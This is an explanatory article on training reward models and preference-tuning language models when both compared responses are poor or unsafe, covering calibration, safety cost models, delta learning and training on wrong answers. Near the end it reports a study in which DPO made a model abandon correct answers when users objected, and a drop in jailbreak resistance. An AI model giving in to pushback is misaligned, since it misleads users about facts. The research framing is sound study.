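Another possibility is to train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and determine afterwards which scores count as acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) suggests adding a calibration layer that turns scores into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. For example, annotators could judge a few thousand responses acceptable or not, and the developer could fit a curve from score to probability of acceptance. This works only if equal scores mean roughly equal quality on different prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. If the reward model gives a wrong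 train answer a score of 2 and a correct one a score of −4, any rising curve will still give the wrong answer a higher probability of acceptance.

Calibration can also concern only which of two responses is better. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on ordered levels of quality from real conversations and finds that the model's choice between two responses is more reliable when their scores are further apart. Accuracy rose to 87% when only the half of the pairs with the largest gaps was kept. But the scores for 2 h 45 min and 3 h 25 min could be far apart even though both answers are wrong, so this kind of calibration wouldn't help a developer who needs to withhold both.

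*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two kinds of label in a single loss. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the probability that A's rating is higher than B's. Some training responses also have a quality label, which restricts their ratings to part of the scale: 1 to 3 for "bad", 4 to 6 for "normal" and 7 to 9 for "good".

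Suppose the model gives A a rating of 2 with probability 0.5, 3 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.2, and gives B a rating of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. A beats B with probability 0.8. If the only label is "A is better", training does not push the model to move A's 0.2 from 7 down to 3, because either rating beats B. If the label adds that both are bad, A must beat B with both ratings between 1 and 3, which has probability 0.6. Moving the 0.2 from 7 to 3 raises that probability to 0.8. The model learns that A is better and that it belongs at the bottom of the scale, which is everything annotators know about the train pair.

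The researchers tested this on role-playing conversations, with 500 questions and 5 to 10 responses to each. A response picked at random was "normal" or "good" only 31.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the response that a Bradley–Terry model scored highest. The figure for their own model was 56.1% without the quality labels and 59.3% with them. The labels helped, but the top response was still bad about two times out of five. Only half of the training data in this comparison had quality labels, so a developer may not need quality labels on every pair.

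Results on general benchmarks were mixed. For the 32-billion-parameter version, adding quality labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the drop came from the labels on the general data, which an AI model assigned and people only lightly corrected. The labels also cut the calibration error on RewardBench, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%, so a developer may have to accept slightly less accurate choices to get better-calibrated scores.

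Ratings can replace a preference only when the two responses' scores differ. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can compute a preference from two responses' scores on the same rubric, but can't work out from a preference which criteria each response met. But the two wrong train answers would both score zero on a rubric whose only criterion is the correct duration, so a developer couldn't compute a preference between them.

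### Similar responses and longer lists

The outside-option model assumes that the odds of choosing A over "neither" don't depend on what else the annotator sees. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation for responses to a single prompt, but say that closely related alternatives would need a more complicated model.

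Two responses from the same assistant are often similar. Suppose A has a score of −1, so that 73% of annotators would reject it on its own. If annotators see A and an exact copy of A, the model predicts that only 58% will reject both, because it counts the copy as a second chance at an acceptable response. But an annotator who rejects the answer 2 h 45 min will also reject its copy, so rejections stay at 73%.

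This can change the sign of a score. If 60% of annotators would accept a response on its own, its score should be 0.41. But if it always appears next to a near copy in the training data, and annotators still accept one of the two 60% of the time, the best-fitting score is −0.29. With four near-identical responses, it is −0.98. An assistant that gives nearly the same answer every time would therefore score lower than an equally good one whose answers vary.

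The number of responses matters for the same reason. If every response has a score of −1, the model predicts that annotators will reject everything 58% of the time with two responses, 40% with four and 15% with sixteen. This drop may be right for poems, since a longer list is more likely to include one that suits the reader's taste. It's wrong for the train question if all sixteen responses contain the same mistake. A team that switches from two responses to four should expect its "neither" rate to change, and shouldn't assume the formula will correct for it.

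*RLHF and IIA* (2023) found that training on longer lists of responses can make a reward model wrong even about which response is better. The paper tested standard reward learning with simulated annotators, most of whom preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred response about 70% of the time, while one trained on lists of four was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Similar responses can cause a reversal like this by splitting the vote. If 60% of annotators like detailed answers and three of the four responses are detailed, each of those gets about 20% of the choices, while the one short answer gets 40%. Pairs avoid this particular problem, which is a reason to offer two responses and an outside option rather than a long list.

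### When the threshold moves

The scores also depend on when annotators gave their verdicts. If the threshold C(x) rises, every R falls by the same amount, and responses that scored just above zero drop below it. The change in the rejection rate gives the size of the rise, because the odds that annotators accept at least one response equal exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)). Among the fourteen pairs of chatbots that Chen and colleagues could follow from 2023 to 2024, rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The odds of acceptance therefore fell from 5.5 to 3.3, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.5 in the threshold. A response that scored 0.3 by the 2023 standard would have scored −0.2 a year later.

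A reward model that trains on both years together learns a zero point somewhere in between. To avoid this, a developer could give the outside option a score m that changes from month to month:

P(neither) = exp(m) / [exp(m) + exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If annotators judged reference pairs every month, their labels would show how m changes while the scores of the responses stay fixed. Frick and colleagues' formula has no monthly term, so their "bad" chatbot represents an average of the standards that voters held over the whole period. With a monthly term, a developer could withhold any response that scores below the current m and still use the older labels to learn how good each response is.

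## What changes when both responses are unsafe?

For the question about the train's journey time, the less bad answer, Response A, is a step toward a good one, because an assistant that copies its method only has to learn to add correctly. Suppose instead that a user asks how to climb aboard a moving train. Response E explains a method and warns that it could be fatal, while Response F explains the same method with no warning. Annotators would be right to call E less harmful, but making its instructions more accurate would make it more dangerous.

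### Why the less harmful response is a risky example

A reward model can learn from the label "E is less harmful" that a warning reduces harm. But SFT on E is risky because it would teach the assistant to give the instructions along with the warning, and the assistant may do the same for other dangerous requests. Training an assistant to copy the wrong journey time of 2 h 45 min is also bad, but that error mostly affects the person who asked, while harmful instructions can hurt people who never used the assistant.

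Developers can unintentionally train a model on unsafe responses. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the best of N sampled responses becomes the "new gold standard" for further training. If all the responses to a prompt are unsafe, this rule on its own makes the least unsafe one the standard.

DPO carries less of this risk because it only raises E's probability relative to F's, and both can fall. But the pair still contains no example of how to decline or what to offer the user instead.

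### What early projects did with unsafe pairs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two datasets from the AI company Anthropic. For the first, annotators asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response, so the conversations tended to improve. For the second, they did red-teaming, deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and chose the more harmful response, so the conversations tended to get worse.

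Labelers can choose the more harmful response instead of the less harmful one without losing information about the order, since a developer can reverse the label. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used pairs labeled this way to train a model that gives lower scores to more harmful responses. But like any relative choice, the label doesn't show whether the other response is safe.

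The bigger problem was the direction of the conversations, which the researchers believed had made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have annotators mostly choose responses that move the conversation in a beneficial direction. One likely reason for the difficulty is that if every turn builds on the worse response, the data contain few examples of an assistant recovering from a bad start. A reward model can learn from such data what to avoid, but not much about what a good response looks like.

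Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) added better responses to such prompts by having a model criticize and revise its own answers. The model trained on these revisions was more harmless than the helpful model that wrote them, but less harmless than one trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm.

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators chose the better response and also recorded which responses were safe. Both were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons. Meta kept these pairs and trained its safety reward model on all of its safety data, mixed with Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and a small share of helpfulness data. It also tested an additional loss that taught the reward model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones:

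| Kind of pair | Share of safety data | Accuracy without the added loss | Accuracy with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, other unsafe | 18% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.5% | 59.9% |

(Meta left out pairs in which the chosen response was unsafe and the other safe, on the grounds that people should prefer safer responses.)

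Random guessing would give 50%, so the reward model learned only a little about which of two unsafe responses was less harmful. The responses may have been too similar in harm to rank, or annotators may have disagreed about them. The added loss barely improved the ranking of these pairs, but it raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. The reward model therefore used the safety labels mainly to learn the difference between safe and unsafe responses.

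Unsafe responses also cluster on certain prompts. The shares in the table imply that 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the two responses to a prompt had been unsafe independently, both would have been unsafe in only 19% of pairs, rather than the actual 35%. Meta left out some pairs, but there would have to be very many of them to explain this difference. Another response to a prompt that has already produced two unsafe ones is therefore less likely to be safe than the overall rate suggests.

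### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

For a dangerous request, the more helpful response is often the more harmful one. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, therefore had annotators judge the two qualities separately. Their dataset contains 166,800 pairs, and the labeling has two main stages:

1. Annotators check each response, together with its prompt, against 19 categories of harm. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. If it is unsafe, annotators also record whether the harm is minor, moderate or severe. GPT-4 suggests labels, which the annotators can correct.
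2. Annotators then see both responses with their safety labels and rank them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Like Nvidia's annotators, they judge each response before comparing the two, so E is less likely to pass just because F is worse.

The severity levels depend on what it would take to repair the damage. People can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm requires professionals or the authorities, and severe harm requires national or international resources. Two responses at the same level can still differ, so under the guidelines annotators decide which is safer unless the content is highly similar. In one pair from the dataset, both responses help with a serious crime and are labeled "severe". Annotators ranked one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. If they had been asked only which response was better, they would have had to weigh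 helpfulness against harmlessness.

Ji and colleagues keep the order of two unsafe responses, but under their guidelines annotators mark a pair as invalid, and so give up its order, if both responses are inaccurate. This makes sense for a safety dataset, where a reward model has to learn, among other things, how harmful a response is.

Separating the questions also seems to make annotators more consistent. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar two-stage process with 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. These rates cover all pairs, so agreement could be lower when both responses are unsafe.

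It is also harder for a model to classify how harmful a response is than whether it is harmful at all. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on their labels, and it distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy. But it assigned the correct level to only 47% of responses with minor harm, compared with 85% for moderate harm and 64% for severe harm. The less harmful response in an unsafe pair may often have only minor harm, and a filter could easily misclassify it as safe.

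### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues use the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together to train a cost model, which works like a reward model except that higher scores mean more harm. Harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below it. If c is the cost, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × c(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × c(less harmful))

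The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for the ranking. The other two use the safety labels s₁ and s₂, which are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero, on the boundary between harmful and harmless, much as the outside option fixes the zero point in Rho and Lee's model.

Suppose the cost model currently gives F a cost of 1 and E a cost of −1, so it wrongly treats E as harmless. The size and direction of the push on each cost depend on the labels:

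| What annotators record | Push on F's cost | Push on E's cost |
|---|---|---|
| F is more harmful, with no safety labels | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| F is more harmful, and both are harmful | +0.39 | +0.61 |
| F is more harmful, and only F is harmful | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| F is more harmful, and both are harmless | −0.61 | −0.39 |

With the ranking alone, training pushes E's cost further below zero, which makes the mistake worse. When annotators also label both responses harmful, the ranking still pushes E's cost down by 0.12, but E's label pushes it up by 0.73, for a net change of +0.61 toward the harmful side. Once E's cost is above zero, the label pushes it up less strongly, and the ranking still keeps it below F's.

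The fixed zero lets a developer set a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues train the assistant to maximize its helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. They increase the weight on cost when the average is above the limit and reduce it when the average is below.

A limit on the average cost doesn't rule out harmful responses. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one response is clearly harmful. In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to −3, which makes it harder for safe responses to offset harmful ones.

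Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. This drop can't be attributed to the cost model alone, because the researchers also added new red-team prompts from the second round onward. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-4, replacing the cost model with a safety classifier led to a much smaller improvement in harmlessness. Using fixed weights for helpfulness and harm also gave a worse balance between the two. The results suggest that the rankings and the safety labels are both useful, although no experiment removed only the pairs with two unsafe responses.

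Ji and colleagues also checked whether a cost of zero, in a cost model trained on their data, marked the same boundary between safe and unsafe responses that people used. They asked annotators to grade the safety of responses, with a grade of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the annotators' boundary.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the ranking part of the loss because, when two responses are both harmless, the cost model must still give the less safe one a higher cost. That is true, but the higher cost can still be below zero, and the last row of the table shows the safety labels pushing both costs down. The cost model can still get the boundary wrong, though. In one example from the paper, the Safe RLHF cost model gives a safe response a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side, while a model trained directly on safety labels gives it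 0.05. Such examples don't show how common the error is.

Leaving out the safety labels creates a more serious problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a cost model with only the Bradley–Terry loss but still treats costs above zero as harmful. That loss doesn't set the zero point, so a model trained this way could rank E and F correctly and still give both a negative cost.

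### Making sure the chosen response is safe

Many recent methods try to avoid training on two unsafe responses. According to *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), safety preference pairs typically contain one safe and one unsafe response. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that the safe response can be a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using the model's own refusals because human-written ones made the model refuse too often and forget other skills.

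A developer could add a safe Response G to the moving-train pair. G would explain the danger and suggest asking the station staff about the next train. Annotators could then compare G with both E and F, and the chosen response in each new pair would be safe enough to imitate. The developer could still use the original ranking of E and F to train a cost model, without presenting E to the assistant as a good example.

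The safe response shouldn't always be a short refusal, though. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* warns that safe responses may be brief and strict while unsafe ones are detailed, and that this imbalance can lead a model to memorize particular examples instead of learning the principle behind them. A model might also learn that short responses are better.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tries to avoid this by choosing from several candidates. The chosen response must be both informative and confidently harmless, which disadvantages curt refusals. The rejected response is the most harmful candidate. The method works as long as at least one candidate is safe, which is less likely on prompts where unsafe responses cluster.

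The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, describes a more automatic approach. For safety prompts, another language model scores each candidate from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the developers select pairs with a large difference in score. But a large difference doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is safe, since scores of 3 and 1 are as far apart as scores of 5 and 3. A minimum score for the chosen response would solve this, provided the scores are accurate. The developers also exclude pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This reduces the risk of teaching the model to prefer a particular length, but it would also remove a one-line refusal paired with a long harmful answer.

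Other methods use a safety label for each response to correct the order within existing pairs. *BSO* (2026) describes one called SafeDPO, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses if only the chosen one is unsafe. It also adds a margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Neither step applies to E and F, because both are unsafe, and swapping them would make the more harmful response the chosen one.

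Rules of this kind can easily fail to cover pairs with two unsafe responses. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a simple baseline that chooses the more helpful response if both are harmless, and the less harmful one "otherwise". But the formula for the second case requires at least one response to be harmless. The word "otherwise" covers a pair like E and F but the formula doesn't, so one engineer might train on E as the chosen response while another leaves the pair out.

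## Can training on the less bad of two poor responses improve a model?

An assistant that learns to prefer Response A (2 h 45 min) to Response B (3 h 25 min) might pick up A's sound method without its addition error. Experiments since 2024 have found gains of this kind, but most used responses from models weaker than the one being trained, and such responses can still be acceptable to a user.

### Copying a response and preferring it

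The SFT loss on a chosen response is

loss = −log π(chosen)

where π(chosen) is the probability that the model in training would write that response to the prompt. The loss is lowest when the model always writes the chosen response, so SFT on the train pair pulls the assistant toward always answering 2 h 45 min.

DPO uses both responses:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

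Here π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly changes in probability count. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with β × log(π/π_ref) as the score. If both responses open with the same words, the contributions of those words to the two logarithms are equal and cancel.

Suppose the starting model writes A 10% of the time and B 5% of the time, and β is 1. SFT and DPO rank two possible results of training in opposite orders:

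| | A | B | Anything else | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 85% | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Both become four times as common | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Both become rarer, B more so | 8% | 1% | 91% | 2.53 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the assistant gives one of the two wrong answers 60% of the time. The SFT loss falls because A is more common, while the DPO loss stays the same because B's probability has grown by the same factor as A's. In the third row, the DPO loss falls by two-thirds and the assistant writes something else 91% of the time. The loss would be the same whether that other answer was 2 h 35 min or something worse than B. Whether DPO helps therefore depends on how the model generalizes from the difference between A and B.

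### Learning from weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve from the difference in quality between two responses, called the delta, even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. The hypothesis predicts that SFT on the chosen response will hurt the model or at best not help, but that preference training on the pair will make the model's responses better than the chosen one.

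For a first test, they took the UltraFeedback preference data and removed every response from a model whose Chatbot Arena rating was near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They then trained that model and a larger one on what was left, and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | After SFT on the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
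|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO and SFT used the same chosen responses, but the larger model scored 8.4 points higher with DPO than with SFT. DPO improved that model by only 0.6 points over its starting point, and slightly lowered its scores on two of the eight benchmarks. This is good evidence that weak pairs do much less harm under DPO than under SFT, and weaker evidence that they help.

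In a second experiment, the student (the model in training) wrote the chosen responses itself, so they were no better than what it could already produce. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from the 3B model in the same family. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2, so the gain didn't come from preference training in general.

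### How a model can overshoot

In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in a response and treated a higher count as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections, so responses with two or three were poor by this measure:

| Training | Sections in the chosen response | Sections in the rejected response | Sections the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
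| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward writing three sections. DPO trained it to produce more sections, and it went far beyond anything in the training data, turning nearly every word into a heading.

This result is convincing evidence that a model can surpass its examples, but it is also a warning, since users don't want 81 headings. A preference for three sections over two doesn't indicate how many would be too many, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Overshooting is less of a worry for accuracy, because a fully correct answer can't be made more correct. But annotators may prefer the less bad response because it is shorter, more cautious or shows more working, and an assistant can take any of these too far.

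### Matching a more expensive dataset

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on a realistic task. Tülu 3 is an openly documented recipe for training language models. Its preference data came from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family write every rejected one. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's response was better. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks:

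| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

The data from Qwen 2.5 3B performed as well as the original. Data from the same pair of small models also raised the score of another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on that model's own preference data gave 54.8.

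The assumption about size was often wrong for individual pairs. GPT-4o's judgments matched it only 80.5% of the time. When Geng and colleagues replaced the labels with GPT-4o's, the student's average was slightly lower, at 62.9.

Qwen 2.5 3B, the most successful chosen model, wasn't really weaker than the student. Its average was about the same, and it solved 63.1% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with the student's 31.2%. The 1.5B model is a better test because it scored 11.4 points below the student overall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5B model got 66.2% right and the 0.5B model got 39.2%. The student's score rose from 76.0% to 79.8% after it was trained to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to the 0.5B model's.

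### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues tested whether the quality of the chosen response or its lead over the rejected one matters more. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model improved more as the average rating difference between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points, but larger differences brought no further gain.

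Improving the chosen responses made little difference once the model that wrote them was about as good as the student. Quality did matter below that level, and the student gained less from the 1.5B model's responses than expected from the size of the difference. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen response must not be significantly worse than what the student would write. With SFT, by contrast, the student improved only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it kept improving as that model got better.

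That threshold is based on little data from models much weaker than the student. Only one of the 21 datasets used chosen responses from a model far weaker than the student, and 18 used chosen responses from models with at least 7 billion parameters. We don't know how quickly the benefit would disappear with still weaker responses.

The threshold is also relative to the student, so it doesn't show whether a response is acceptable. GPT-4o gave the 3B model's chosen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original Tülu 3 data. Most annotators would probably accept a typical response with a score of 3.98. The 1.5B model got two-thirds of GSM8K right, so on similar problems at most 34% of its pairs could contain two wrong answers. With the 3B model, the limit is 22%. Delta learning works on data from weak models, but these experiments don't isolate the pairs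 in which both responses failed.

### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier is defined by a direction in d-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. At 36° the accuracy is 80%, and at 90° it is 50%, no better than chance.

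Two teachers label random points, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. On average, each step moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training can improve the student if

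(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's errors. It is usually small when d is large, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition once d exceeds 2,000. The theorem also requires large enough batches, a small learning rate and training that stops in time.

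The improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three classifiers are perpendicular, the geometry implies that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, up from 80%. If training never stopped, the student would end up pointing in the direction of the teachers' difference, and its accuracy would fall to about 57% because that difference is a correct but weak signal.

The condition depends on the gap between the teachers' accuracies rather than their level, so teachers that are right 40% and 30% of the time would work just as well. But the student learns only from points where one teacher is right and the other is wrong. With only two classes, two wrong labels for the same point are identical, so the two parts of the update cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't cover what an assistant learns from two wrong answers that differ, such as two wrong journey times.

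### Training on wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this in an earlier study, *Varying Shades of Wrong*. They had language models answer questions, discarded every correct answer, and trained on pairs of the wrong ones. They chose four tasks in which some wrong answers are measurably closer to correct than others. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11.

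In practice a developer wouldn't have the correct answer to measure against, so Yao and colleagues first asked whether a language model could tell which of two wrong answers was closer. The average accuracy over all their methods was 55.3%, barely above chance. A rule that prefers the longer answer was right slightly less than half the time. The best method had GPT-4o grade several answers to the same question from 0 to 5 and kept only the pairs with large differences in score:

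| How GPT-4o judged the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 56.2% |
| Direct comparison, keeping verdicts that survived a swap in order | 62.4% |
| Scores, keeping the half of pairs with the largest gaps | 64.1% |
| Scores, keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps | 70.9% |

The filter works partly because GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same score even when one was closer to correct, but it leaves 90% of the pairs unused. GPT-4o was also about 20% less accurate when judging its own wrong answers than when judging the other two models', so an assistant may be a poor judge of its own failures.

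Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 4,000 pairs for each version of the experiment. These are the results with the strictest filter and wrong answers from all three models:

| Task | How they scored a wrong answer | Average score of wrong answers | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill three blanks from given facts | Share of blanks filled correctly | 0.466 → 0.520 | 55.5% → 56.5% |
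| Shortest path | Closeness to the shortest length | 0.750 → 0.843 | 14.2% → 30.3% |
| Biography | Share of facts with support in Wikipedia | 0.532 → 0.687 | 2.7% → 12.9% |
| Commonsense question | Plausibility, as another model rated it | 0.312 → 0.346 | 66.9% → 67.7% |

The remaining wrong answers became less wrong, and the model gave more correct answers, although the training included none. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.0 points in this version and 4.5 points across all eight. Almost all of the gain came from the shortest-path and biography tasks, where the model writes its own answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, the gain was about a point, which could easily be noise because each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions.

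Calibration error also fell, by 0.044 on average and by 0.094 in the best version, which used direct comparisons instead of scores. With the strictest filter, calibration got worse on two of the four tasks. Yao and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on easy distinctions doesn't learn to make fine ones.

More accurate labels didn't reliably lead to more accurate models. Labels taken directly from the measure of wrongness, and so always right by that measure, raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while GPT-4o's imperfect labels raised it by 7.0. This may be because the perfect labels included many pairs with tiny differences, while the filter kept pairs with large ones. That would agree with Geng and colleagues' finding about the size of the delta. But some of the gain may come from making wrong answers less likely in general, regardless of how they're ranked. Training on reversed labels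 would help separate these explanations.

Yao and colleagues got larger gains from pairs that included a correct answer. On the three tasks where they tried both kinds of pairs, the best data pairing a correct answer with a wrong one raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with about 6 points for the best wrong-only data. On two related tasks that the model hadn't trained on, wrong-only training brought its wrong answers closer to the correct ones but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

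Wrong answers are much more like both-bad pairs than answers from weak models are, but the match isn't perfect, since a path of length 6 instead of 5 might be good enough for a traveler. All four tasks also have a sensible measure of how close an answer is to correct, which many requests lack. The results make it plausible that the label "A is better" would help an assistant with the train question. They are much weaker evidence about two poor essays, and no evidence about two dangerous sets of instructions.

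### The model learns every consistent difference

DPO reinforces whatever sets the chosen responses apart, including traits unrelated to why annotators preferred them. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 3B was better than the 1.5B model at most tasks but worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. After DPO on pairs that favored the 3B model's responses, the trained model's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with a fall to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught the model the 3B model's weakness along with its strengths.

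Later open models use delta learning on a large scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes pairing completions that no longer provided a useful training signal with even worse ones. In 125,000 pairs, about half of the DPO data for the 7B version, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A 32B model is not a weak teacher for a 7B student, so Olmo 3's success is not evidence about pairs with poor chosen responses.

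Training on these pairs also made the 7B model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, a side effect that nobody would notice by reading the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then pushed back with each of 11 messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7B model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model wrongly gave way.

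The cause seems to be the difference between the two teachers. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on their pairs alone produced a student that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the chosen responses raised the student's rate by less than half as much as DPO did, so copying the teacher was not the main cause.

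Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how a fixed pair of models makes irrelevant differences easy to learn. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature can then identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

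If the chosen responses come from a model that uses bold type in 80% of its responses, and the rejected ones from a model that uses it in 20%, bold type alone can distinguish chosen from rejected responses with 80% accuracy, however many pairs the developer collects. In one dataset, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems. In another, Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs.

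Curci and colleagues trained a 1B model on the same prompts with different responses. Its average score rose by 4.80 points with the original data, in which many models wrote responses and a language model judged them. With responses from a single pair of models, it fell by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs. Models trained on responses from a single pair learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately, but they didn't do better on the benchmarks. Using responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models trained, although the results remained well below those with judged data.

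This seems to contradict Geng and colleagues' success with a single pair of generators. The two teams used different student models, generators and training settings, and we can't tell which difference matters. Curci and colleagues often took chosen responses from models much stronger than their students, so their results are about how reliable a single pair of generators is rather than the quality of the chosen response.

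The problem could also affect pairs that people label. If most of a developer's both-bad pairs match a new assistant's response with an old one's, and annotators usually find the new one less bad, a model trained with DPO can learn the new assistant's style instead of the reasons for the annotators' choices. Drawing both responses from a varied pool of models makes this less likely.

### When both responses become less likely

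DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely, as in the last row of this section's first table. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell sharply after DPO, on both training and test prompts. This is undesirable if the chosen response is good, but if both responses are bad, a developer wants both to become less likely, provided that the assistant writes something better instead.

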